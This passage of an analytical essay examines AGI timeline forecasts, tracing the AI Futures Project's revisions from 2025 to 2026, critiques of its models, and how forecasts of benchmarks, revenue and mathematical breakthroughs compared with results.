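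Self-selection is harder to dismiss as an explanation. It would explain the predictions of both Legg, who presumably helped found an AGI company because he thought AGI was achievable, and the safety leaders, most of whom have no AI products to sell.

The usual defense of insiders' forecasts is that insiders know more. 80,000 Hours thinks that company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. Altman says in Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026) that progress inside the leading laboratories has been faster than he expected. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who thought that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. Employees also use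 AI far more than most people do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that, by August 2026, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee.

But secret models can explain only a temporary gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts. If a company's internal models are nine months ahead of its public ones, its employees could reasonably revise their dates nine months before everyone else. Everything that Amodei could have seen in an unreleased model in October 2024 was probably public by the spring of 2026, when the median LEAP expert still gave 2050. Either outsiders are very slow to draw the right conclusions from what they see, or insiders have other reasons for their early dates. The Anthropic survey also suggests that secret models are not the explanation, because employees who relied on better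 models would probably have rated today's AI more highly than the public did. However, the employees may have answered only about publicly available models.

The gap between companies' internal and public models could grow. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects companies to hold back their best models for longer, because preparing a public release takes effort they could put into building the next model. If progress speeds up, a nine-month lead will also represent a larger difference in ability.

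Anthropic could test some of these explanations on its own staff, since people from every department answered the survey. If inside information matters most, researchers who work with unreleased models should expect faster progress than lawyers and salespeople with similar shareholdings. If everyone gives the same answers, a better explanation is money, company culture or self-selection. Surveying new employees on their first day and again six months later would help distinguish between these three. Early forecasts on the first day would point to self-selection, while forecasts that became earlier over the six months would suggest that people had learned or absorbed something at the company. Surveying former employees who have sold their shares would show whether money had made a difference.

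Forecasts from outsiders with inside access would provide another test. Amodei has promised to give independent evaluators such as METR employee-level access. If evaluators who own no shares give the same dates as the staff, money becomes a less likely explanation, although evaluators are also self-selected. Patel proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Insiders would then have much less private information, and if their dates were still decades earlier than everyone else's, unreleased models could not be the reason.

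## The AI Futures Project's revisions from April 2025 to August 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, publishes its forecasters' median dates, the model behind them and the reasons for most changes. Company leaders and safety researchers rarely explain their dates in enough detail for readers to see what changed their minds. The project's main forecasters are Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland. Both moved their dates later by years during 2025, then earlier again in 2026.

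### The most likely year and the median

The group became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research. In the story, a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence arrive within months of each other in 2027. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By AGI they mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI, their term for AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Both medians were later than 2027, the year in which many readers thought the story's title predicted AGI would arrive.

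Their modal forecast was 2027, the single year they considered most likely. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving in 2025, 12% in 2026, 20% in 2027, 17% in 2028 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year is only 35%, and the median falls late in 2028. The median is usually later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

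The *AI 2027* story as a whole was less likely than its date. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors chose what they thought most likely on the large questions, then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they gave the AIs a specific set of goals that Lifland recalled thinking was perhaps 10 or 20% likely.

Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the group started the first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing about the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland's forecast had moved earlier, from 2060 in 2021 to 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. He attributes one of those changes partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner.

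### The first model and its critics

The story came with a model for forecasting when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two versions started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Each forecaster guessed how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need (10 years for Lifland, six weeks for Jurkovic), and the model extrapolated the growth in time horizons until they reached that length.

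Much depended on the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave a bit under half of their probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes about four. A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what this implies. The time needed for *n* doublings is

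4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

The first ten doublings take 29 months and the next ten take 10 months. All the remaining doublings together take five and a half months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median date of 2035.

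According to titotal, the authors had treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the most important numbers in the model, and had given weak reasons for expecting the curve to accelerate. One of those reasons was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if older models waited longer for release, more time separated them from newer models than the release dates suggest, and recent progress has been slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to drop that argument.

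The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes in its timelines model, according to its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. One was a bug in how the model calculated how much AI helps AI research, and fixing it moved the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. All the corrections, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own, moved the median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group called such corrections normal in a young field. It also argued that people can't avoid acting on some guess about AGI, since anyone who spends years at law school is betting that it won't come too soon.

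The group defended the accelerating curve and said it should have given the idea more weight. Its main argument is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. So if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

That argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. The horizon could double at a steady pace until it reached a century, and acceleration after that would come too late to affect the date of a superhuman coder. The group's second argument, meant to fill this gap, is that long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do, so an AI that can manage a 1,000-year project should need little extra skill for a 2,000-year one. This is plausible, but nobody has data on tasks anywhere near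 that long.

### The later dates of 2025

The corrections moved Lifland's own forecast, though by less than they moved the model. The AI Futures Project lists these median dates for AGI:

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: the first model, adjusted for its possible faults |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
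| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | Broad agreement with the views of Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events moving more slowly than in the story. Lifland: early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with personal adjustments |

Over nine months, Kokotajlo moved his date about two and a half years later, and Lifland moved his about three and a half years later. The passing of time can explain at most nine months of either change.

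### How the new model works

The AI Futures Project published its new model in *AI Futures Model* on 31 December 2025. The model replaced the superhuman coder with a somewhat easier milestone, the Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

The model measures progress in "effective compute", the computing power used for training multiplied by software efficiency. A company with three times as many chips and methods that need only a third as much computing for the same result has nine times the effective compute.

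The model estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder from how METR's 80% time horizon has risen with effective compute. It extends that relationship until the horizon is as long as the forecaster thinks the milestone requires. By default the curve accelerates, but users of the group's website can choose a plain exponential instead.

Next, the model estimates when a leading company will have that much effective compute. The supply of chips and researchers keeps growing, though more slowly than in recent years. AI also speeds up the research. Better coding AIs let researchers set up experiments faster, and the experiments lead to more efficient software, which produces better coding AIs. This loop is slowed because experiments still have to wait for chips and new ideas get harder to find.

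Once coding is automated, progress depends mainly on what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. An AI that matches the best human researcher at this is a Superhuman AI Researcher. The group then uses the model to estimate when AI will surpass top experts in other fields, but describes its conversion from research skill to general ability as very rough.

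The computer repeats this many times with different settings, drawn from the ranges each forecaster considers plausible, and the results form a probability distribution. The forecasters then adjust the distribution by judgment. Lifland moved the median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

### Why the new model gave later dates

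With Lifland's median settings, the old model had put a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI gives less help to research before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Revised estimates of various settings, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | 1 year |
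| Experiments need computing power as well as labor | 1 year |

Only about seven months of this revision came from 80% horizons rising more slowly than the group expected. The group said that improvements to its model changed its views more than new evidence did. It had not noticed that the old model assumed software never gets harder to improve. Someone could have pointed this out in April 2025, so this part of the revision corrected a mistake rather than responding to new evidence.

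Lifland had partly allowed for such mistakes. In April 2025, his own median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, more than a year later than the model's.

In his notes on the new model, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates. He planned to revisit the question in one to three months and expected to move his forecast somewhat earlier when he did. By the averaging rule, he should already have given early dates more weight. He may have wanted time to think, but in that case his published date was a little later than the one he believed.

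In February 2026, METR published a different sort of criticism in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Thomas Kwa counted 33 adjustable numbers in the AI Futures Project's model. Changing just one of them, which controls how much easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle that number's value.

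Kwa built an alternative with eight adjustable numbers and no time horizons. If AI automates a share *f* of research tasks and does them very quickly, people can concentrate on the rest, and their labor goes

1 / (1 − f)

times as far. That is twice as far when half the tasks are automated and a hundred times as far at 99%. In Kwa's model *f* approaches 100% without ever reaching it, and the median date for 99% is late 2032. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the work and put little weight on the exact year, but concluded that the more complicated model's findings were "fairly robust to simplifications". The agreement is modest support, because Kwa based the simpler model on the group's and took many of its numbers from other forecasters' guesses.

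### The update of April 2026

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published on April 2, moved the forecasts earlier, as expected. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters' AGI dates also moved about a year and a half earlier.

This time most of the reasons for the revision were new developments. METR had revised its tests, and the new version showed a faster trend. Three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had kept up the rapid growth seen since 2024. Kokotajlo therefore shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

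Other evidence also suggested earlier dates. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also stood by even earlier predictions, but the group counted this as only slight evidence because many others expected later dates.

A plain exponential shows how much Kokotajlo's two changes matter. The best model's 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours that April, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. A three-year horizon is then 6,000 hours, and the old and new assumptions give

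log₂(6,000 / 1.5) × 5.5 = 11.97 × 5.5 ≈ 66 months

log₂(2,000 / 1.5) × 4 = 10.38 × 4 ≈ 42 months

The two changes together bring the date forward by two years. Changing only the doubling time gives 48 months, and changing only the required horizon gives 57. The doubling time matters more because dividing the required horizon by three removes fewer than two of the twelve doublings. This fits Lifland's forecast, which moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's although the update mentions no change to Lifland's required horizon.

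Forty-two months of plain exponential growth from April 2026 would end in October 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's actual median. His median is earlier because his settings make each doubling easier than the last and because AI helps with the research. When he tried a plain exponential in December, keeping his other settings the same, his forecast for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. That five-year shift was far larger than the effect of everything the group learned between January and April.

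Even so, the April revision looks reasonable. In December Kokotajlo thought benchmark progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two. Three months later it hadn't slowed, which should lead someone with that view to forecast an earlier date.

### Coding speed and revenue

The group's next update, on August 16, was its last before November 10. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded much of what titotal and Kwa had said about time horizons. They acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough, and that people who disagree about the shape of the curve get very different dates. The group kept the time-horizon method but added two others.

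Its favorite was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo had written in December that he would rather extrapolate this than time horizons, if only he had the data. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates the amount above 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. A simple version of the method then gives

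log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) × 5 = 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

or May 2028. The full model lets the pace change as AI takes over more of the work.

An advantage of this method is that the forecast depends less on the uplift required for an Automated Coder. If that were 40, the date would be only about five months later. Uncertainty about the current uplift matters more. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April 2026, gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, starting from 1.04 gives a date in the spring of 2030, about two and a half years later than the September 2027 date obtained by starting from 4.

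The doubling time also relies heavily on estimates by Anthropic's staff, which had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The amount above 1 had therefore doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to about three and a half months because Anthropic's latest model was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. The doubling time is still right if employees always exaggerate by the same proportion, but it is too short if they have become more enthusiastic as the product has improved.

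The other new method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guessed what a company's annual revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder, and extrapolated to that figure, assuming that revenue growth would slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. Revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company reserves for customers, so it is a less direct measure of ability.

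Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But the methods share most of their underlying model, and he chose the required horizon, uplift and revenue himself. The group admits that its members may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing their numbers, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results when he chose his uplift numbers.

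These are the group's forecasts for an Automated Coder, with Halstead giving one for the first time in August:

| Forecaster | January median | April median | August median | August 10% and 90% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 and April 2030 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 and January 2050 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 and October 2070 |

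The group said its dates hadn't changed much since April, which was true of the medians. The forecasters' ranges differ far more. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that coding would still need people after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance that it would after October 2070. Halstead thought the model's forecast was overconfident, and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

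Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, use the same model and see the same evidence, yet their medians were more than two years apart. When a reader pointed out that they weren't converging, one of the authors agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". Their disagreement suggests that the model explains a forecaster's date but does little to determine it, because so many of its settings are personal guesses.

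The August update also specified that the forecast dates now apply if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The group's earlier documents implied that it was allowing for slowdowns, but some of its members assumed there would be none. The new assumption may therefore account for a little of the change in the forecasts since April.

In July, the group also published an essay that, according to Axios, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world has time to prepare. That date is separate from the group's forecasts.

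### The 2034 headline

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and December 2030 in January 2026, about two and a half years later than his original estimate. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), published on October 12, 2026, got both years wrong, reporting that he had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January.

The 2034 date was for superintelligence. Further down, the article itself puts autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, the same dates TechCentral.ie had reported on January 7.

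2034 probably wasn't Kokotajlo's date for superintelligence either. The AI Futures Project's website originally showed the model's results with Lifland's settings, and the group complained that newspapers including *The Guardian* and *The Independent* had presented these as Kokotajlo's view. The newspapers had also compared the results with 2027, which was the earlier most likely year, not an earlier median. The December announcement also mentions 2034, but as Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder under a plain exponential and as the AGI date from a different organization's model.

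The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. It also wrote to each publication, according to a discussion under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Only one replied, and it denied any mistake in its article.

By October the figure was also out of date, because the group had moved its forecasts earlier twice since January. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was by then November 2027. A reader's comment on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put Kokotajlo's median for AGI less than two and a half years away, or early 2029 at the latest. The article announced a delay to 2034, at least five years later than that.

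## How recent forecasts compared with results

Nobody can yet check forecasts of AGI in 2030 or 2050, but many of the people who made them also forecast test scores, revenue and progress in mathematics for 2025 and 2026. In October 2026, Todd, who forecasts for the LEAP panel, compared some of these forecasts with what had happened and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, AI experts did better, and company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic.

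Two other collections give a more mixed picture. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored an online survey about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades famous people's public predictions. The main results are:

| Forecast | Who made it | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: 40% by end of 2025 | 2025 survey, median | 40.7% | Almost none |
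| OSWorld (simple computer use): 60% by end of 2025 | 2025 survey, median | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Cybench (hacking exercises): 62% by end of 2025 | 2025 survey, median | 82% | Too slow |
| FrontierMath: 32% by end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming): 23% by end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by end of 2025 | Too slow |
| 80% time horizon: 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | LEAP experts, median | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 | Almost certainly too slow |
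| Work tasks done with AI's help: 4% by end of 2025 | Most LEAP panelists | 5.7% | A little too slow |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue: $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
| Largest AI company's revenue: $38 billion a year in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| Overall pace of events | *AI 2027* | 70–90% as fast | Somewhat too fast |
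| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 2.3% chance | Superforecasters, 2022 | July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics: about 2054 | AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 | Too slow |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem, or helps to, by 2030: 20% chance | LEAP experts, 2025 | September 2026 | Too slow |
| No large effect on GDP or employment yet | Most forecasters | None so far | About right |
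| AI smarter than any human by end of 2025 | Musk | Did not happen | Too fast |
| AI writes 90% of code in 2025 | Amodei | Did not happen | Too fast |

### Benchmarks and time horizons

The two FrontierMath forecasts are hard to reconcile. The survey's respondents were almost exactly right about the end of 2025. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and knew more than the respondents had, but still expected a lower score at the end of 2026 than they had forecast for the end of 2025. Most of the panel was less optimistic than Todd.

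Some of the survey's respondents answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and others answered afterwards. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3 scored 24%, which already exceeded the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025. The later group, whom o3 had just surprised, gave much higher forecasts, which did a lot to raise the survey's overall median to an accurate 40%.

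The LEAP panel also disagreed widely about LiveCodeBench Pro. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of its hard problems by 2030, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Even when the median forecast is low, a sizable minority can make forecasts that turn out to be much more accurate. The institute plans to identify those people and see what else they believe.

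The time horizon forecast aged fastest. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had nearly reached that figure. Strictly speaking, 3 hours 6 minutes was still below the experts' forecast. But even if horizons went on doubling only every seven months, the old rate, the figure at the end of December would be

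3.1 × 2^(7.8/7) ≈ 6.7 hours

which is about double what the experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. At the same old rate, it would happen around February 2027.

### Revenue and the pace of *AI 2027*

Companies usually report annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. This can be far above what a fast-growing company earns in a calendar year, but forecasters predicted the annualized figure too, so the comparison is fair. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, forecasts were too low again in 2025, when respondents to that year's survey underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

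Todd may have made the opposite mistake with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. OpenAI seems to have overestimated its own revenue. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes an October report that it was $20 billion below the company's earlier projections.

*AI 2027* underestimated revenue but predicted faster progress overall than has occurred. Its writers first estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August 2026 they raised this to between 70% and 90%. If that pace holds, events that the scenario places in April 2027, 24 months after publication, would take 27 to 34 months and happen between the summer of 2027 and early 2028. The writers had given 2027 as their most likely year for AGI rather than their median, so a small delay is roughly what they expected.

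The size of the delay depends on the measure. In the first grading, METR's 80% horizon was rising at 1.04 times the pace of a typical *AI 2027* trajectory, but only 0.66 times the pace of the original *AI 2027* curve, which contained an error. Naam finds a much larger gap, calculating that the 80% horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google see in their own work. He is comparing a forecast about benchmark tasks with messy research inside companies, so this mostly shows that *AI 2027* overestimated how well benchmark skill would carry over to real work.

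### Mathematics

Forecasters made their biggest mistakes about mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 estimated when AI would solve such a problem. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave the LEAP experts an easier condition, under which AI could either solve a problem or "substantially assist" in a solution.

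On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that such a flow can develop a singularity, where the equations break down, in a finite time. An internal AI system produced the proof, and the company also published it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

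The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been training the model only since late August. On September 1, after hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems, the company set it to work on all six. Up to 10,000 copies worked at once for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. People with access to the unreleased model therefore failed to predict a result that was about a week away.

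Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems for nearly a year. Buckmaster said OpenAI began its effort only after receiving information about their work. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen that work before its release, though it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. This dispute over credit hardly affects the LEAP forecast, because Buckmaster and Alpöge were also using AI.

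OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more open problems on October 6. The mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) were as surprised as the forecasters. Tim Santens had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognized one of his favorite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems.

On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checking programs by the next day. Nobody has a readable version. Alpöge tried to produce one, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of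 slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

Alpöge played a larger role than OpenAI's staff did in September. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. On the same day, he and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. Brune and van Erven (2026) note in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* that OpenAI's proof needs an outside force to drive the fluid, while Alpöge and Buckmaster's covers the unforced case.

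The researchers' date of 2054 looks 28 years too late, but a median date doesn't rule out earlier success. Suppose they thought the chance was the same every year. A 50% chance over 29 years then gives

1 − 0.5^(1.7/29) ≈ 4%

for the 1.7 years between the survey and OpenAI's announcement. The LEAP experts' 20% by the end of 2030 covers about 5.3 years, and the chance for the first year alone is

1 − 0.8^(1/5.3) ≈ 4%

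On this assumption, the two forecasts gave nearly the same probability to what happened, although they sound far apart. Someone who makes 25 forecasts with a 4% chance each should expect one to come true, so bad luck would be a more plausible explanation if only one problem had been solved. But the Riemann hypothesis was solved ten weeks later, and hundreds of smaller problems were solved in between, which suggests that the forecasters had misjudged AI's ability.

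Todd gave only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, and offers two reasons. Todd did not expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new ideas. Many others evidently believed in this gap. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even skeptical computer scientists would have named AI solving a Millennium problem as a sign that it was time to panic.

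A few people did much better. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had beaten people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would beat them at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) says that mathematicians took this for a joke because it rested on two data points, but that the estimate now looks conservative. The argument was still weak, because someone free to choose any two games could have extrapolated to almost any decade.

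### Forecasts that were right or too fast

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd finds they were right. AI revenue has grown rapidly, but $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of the US economy, and not all of it comes from American customers. AI's output also has to pass through slower human steps before it is worth anything to a business. *The Wire* quotes a study of coding agents which found that reviewing the extra code "absorbed" the time saved, so companies didn't finish more software.

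Company leaders made most of the predictions that expected progress too soon. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its twelve forecasts, and only one, for an Olympiad gold medal, had come true. The misses included predictions by Musk and Amodei, Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

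Todd judges the leaders less harshly, suggesting that what they said would happen in six months usually happened in six to eighteen. This is a useful rough correction, but it allows long delays for longer forecasts. A two-year forecast would have up to six years to come true, and Musk's March 2024 prediction for 2025 couldn't be counted wrong until about 2029.

### Why so many forecasts were too slow

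Todd blames some of the errors on compromise between two trends. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to its earlier pace, so Todd often chose a figure about halfway between. Cotra did something similar in January 2026. The best model, released in late November, had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Thirteen months of doubling every seven months gives

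5 × 2^(13/7) ≈ 18 hours

by the end of 2026, and doubling every four months gives

5 × 2^(13/4) ≈ 48 hours

Cotra started from a figure slightly under 20 hours and raised it to 24 in case the faster trend continued.

A forecaster who thinks the two trends equally likely can reasonably compromise on a figure in between, knowing that it will probably be wrong whichever trend continues. A better forecast would give both figures and the probability of each. It is a mistake, however, to keep giving the slow trend half the weight after new results have made it unlikely. Todd says the forecasts for the panel no longer had this problem by the end of 2025.

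Another error came from reading test scores as if each percentage point were equally hard to gain. At low scores, Todd writes, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so it works better to look at the odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems missed. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% before o3 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Two ways of extending that year's gain for nine more months, to September 2026, give:

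| Starting score, end of 2024 | Same gain in percentage points | Same growth in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 70% | 91% |
| 24% (o3) | 53% | 55% |

The actual score was 94%. Projecting growth in odds from the first starting point gives a figure close to that, but projecting from the second does not, even though the two scores are only weeks apart. A forecaster who understood the curve perfectly could therefore still have predicted far too low a score. The choice of starting point mattered more than the choice of scale, and nobody could have known in advance which starting point to use.

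### Problems with scoring forecasts early

Todd's review came out in October 2026 but includes several forecasts for the end of that year, which favors the conclusion that forecasters underestimated progress. A model that scores 50% in May immediately shows that a forecast of 30% by December was too low, but a forecast of 99% can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. Todd's own revenue forecast is one of those still unresolved.

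The 2025 survey avoids this problem because every question had the same deadline and Epoch AI scored the forecasts afterwards. The median forecasts were close to the actual results on four of the five benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench. This assessment is much less critical than Todd's, though the survey's revenue forecasts were far too low.

The results also depend on which forecasts are checked. An older analysis by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Todd's review relies heavily on benchmarks and revenue. AI Forecast Ledger has the opposite bias because it looks for the "loudest" predictions, and predictions of little change rarely attract attention.

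Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey against progress by 2023 and judged the researchers' forecasts "just right" overall. Within three years, the same kind of experts were badly wrong about mathematics, so accuracy over one period may be a poor guide to accuracy in the next.

The misses are also less numerous than they look, because one strong model can raise the scores on every test at once. The 2022 tournament shows how misleading a simple count can be. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that superforecasters had assigned to the results AI went on to achieve. They were 9.3% for MATH (competition problems), 7.2% for MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), 20.1% for QuALITY (questions about long texts) and 2.3%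 for Olympiad gold. If these were independent, the chance of all four would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 32,000. But someone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four for the same reason, so it makes more sense to count one large error than four.

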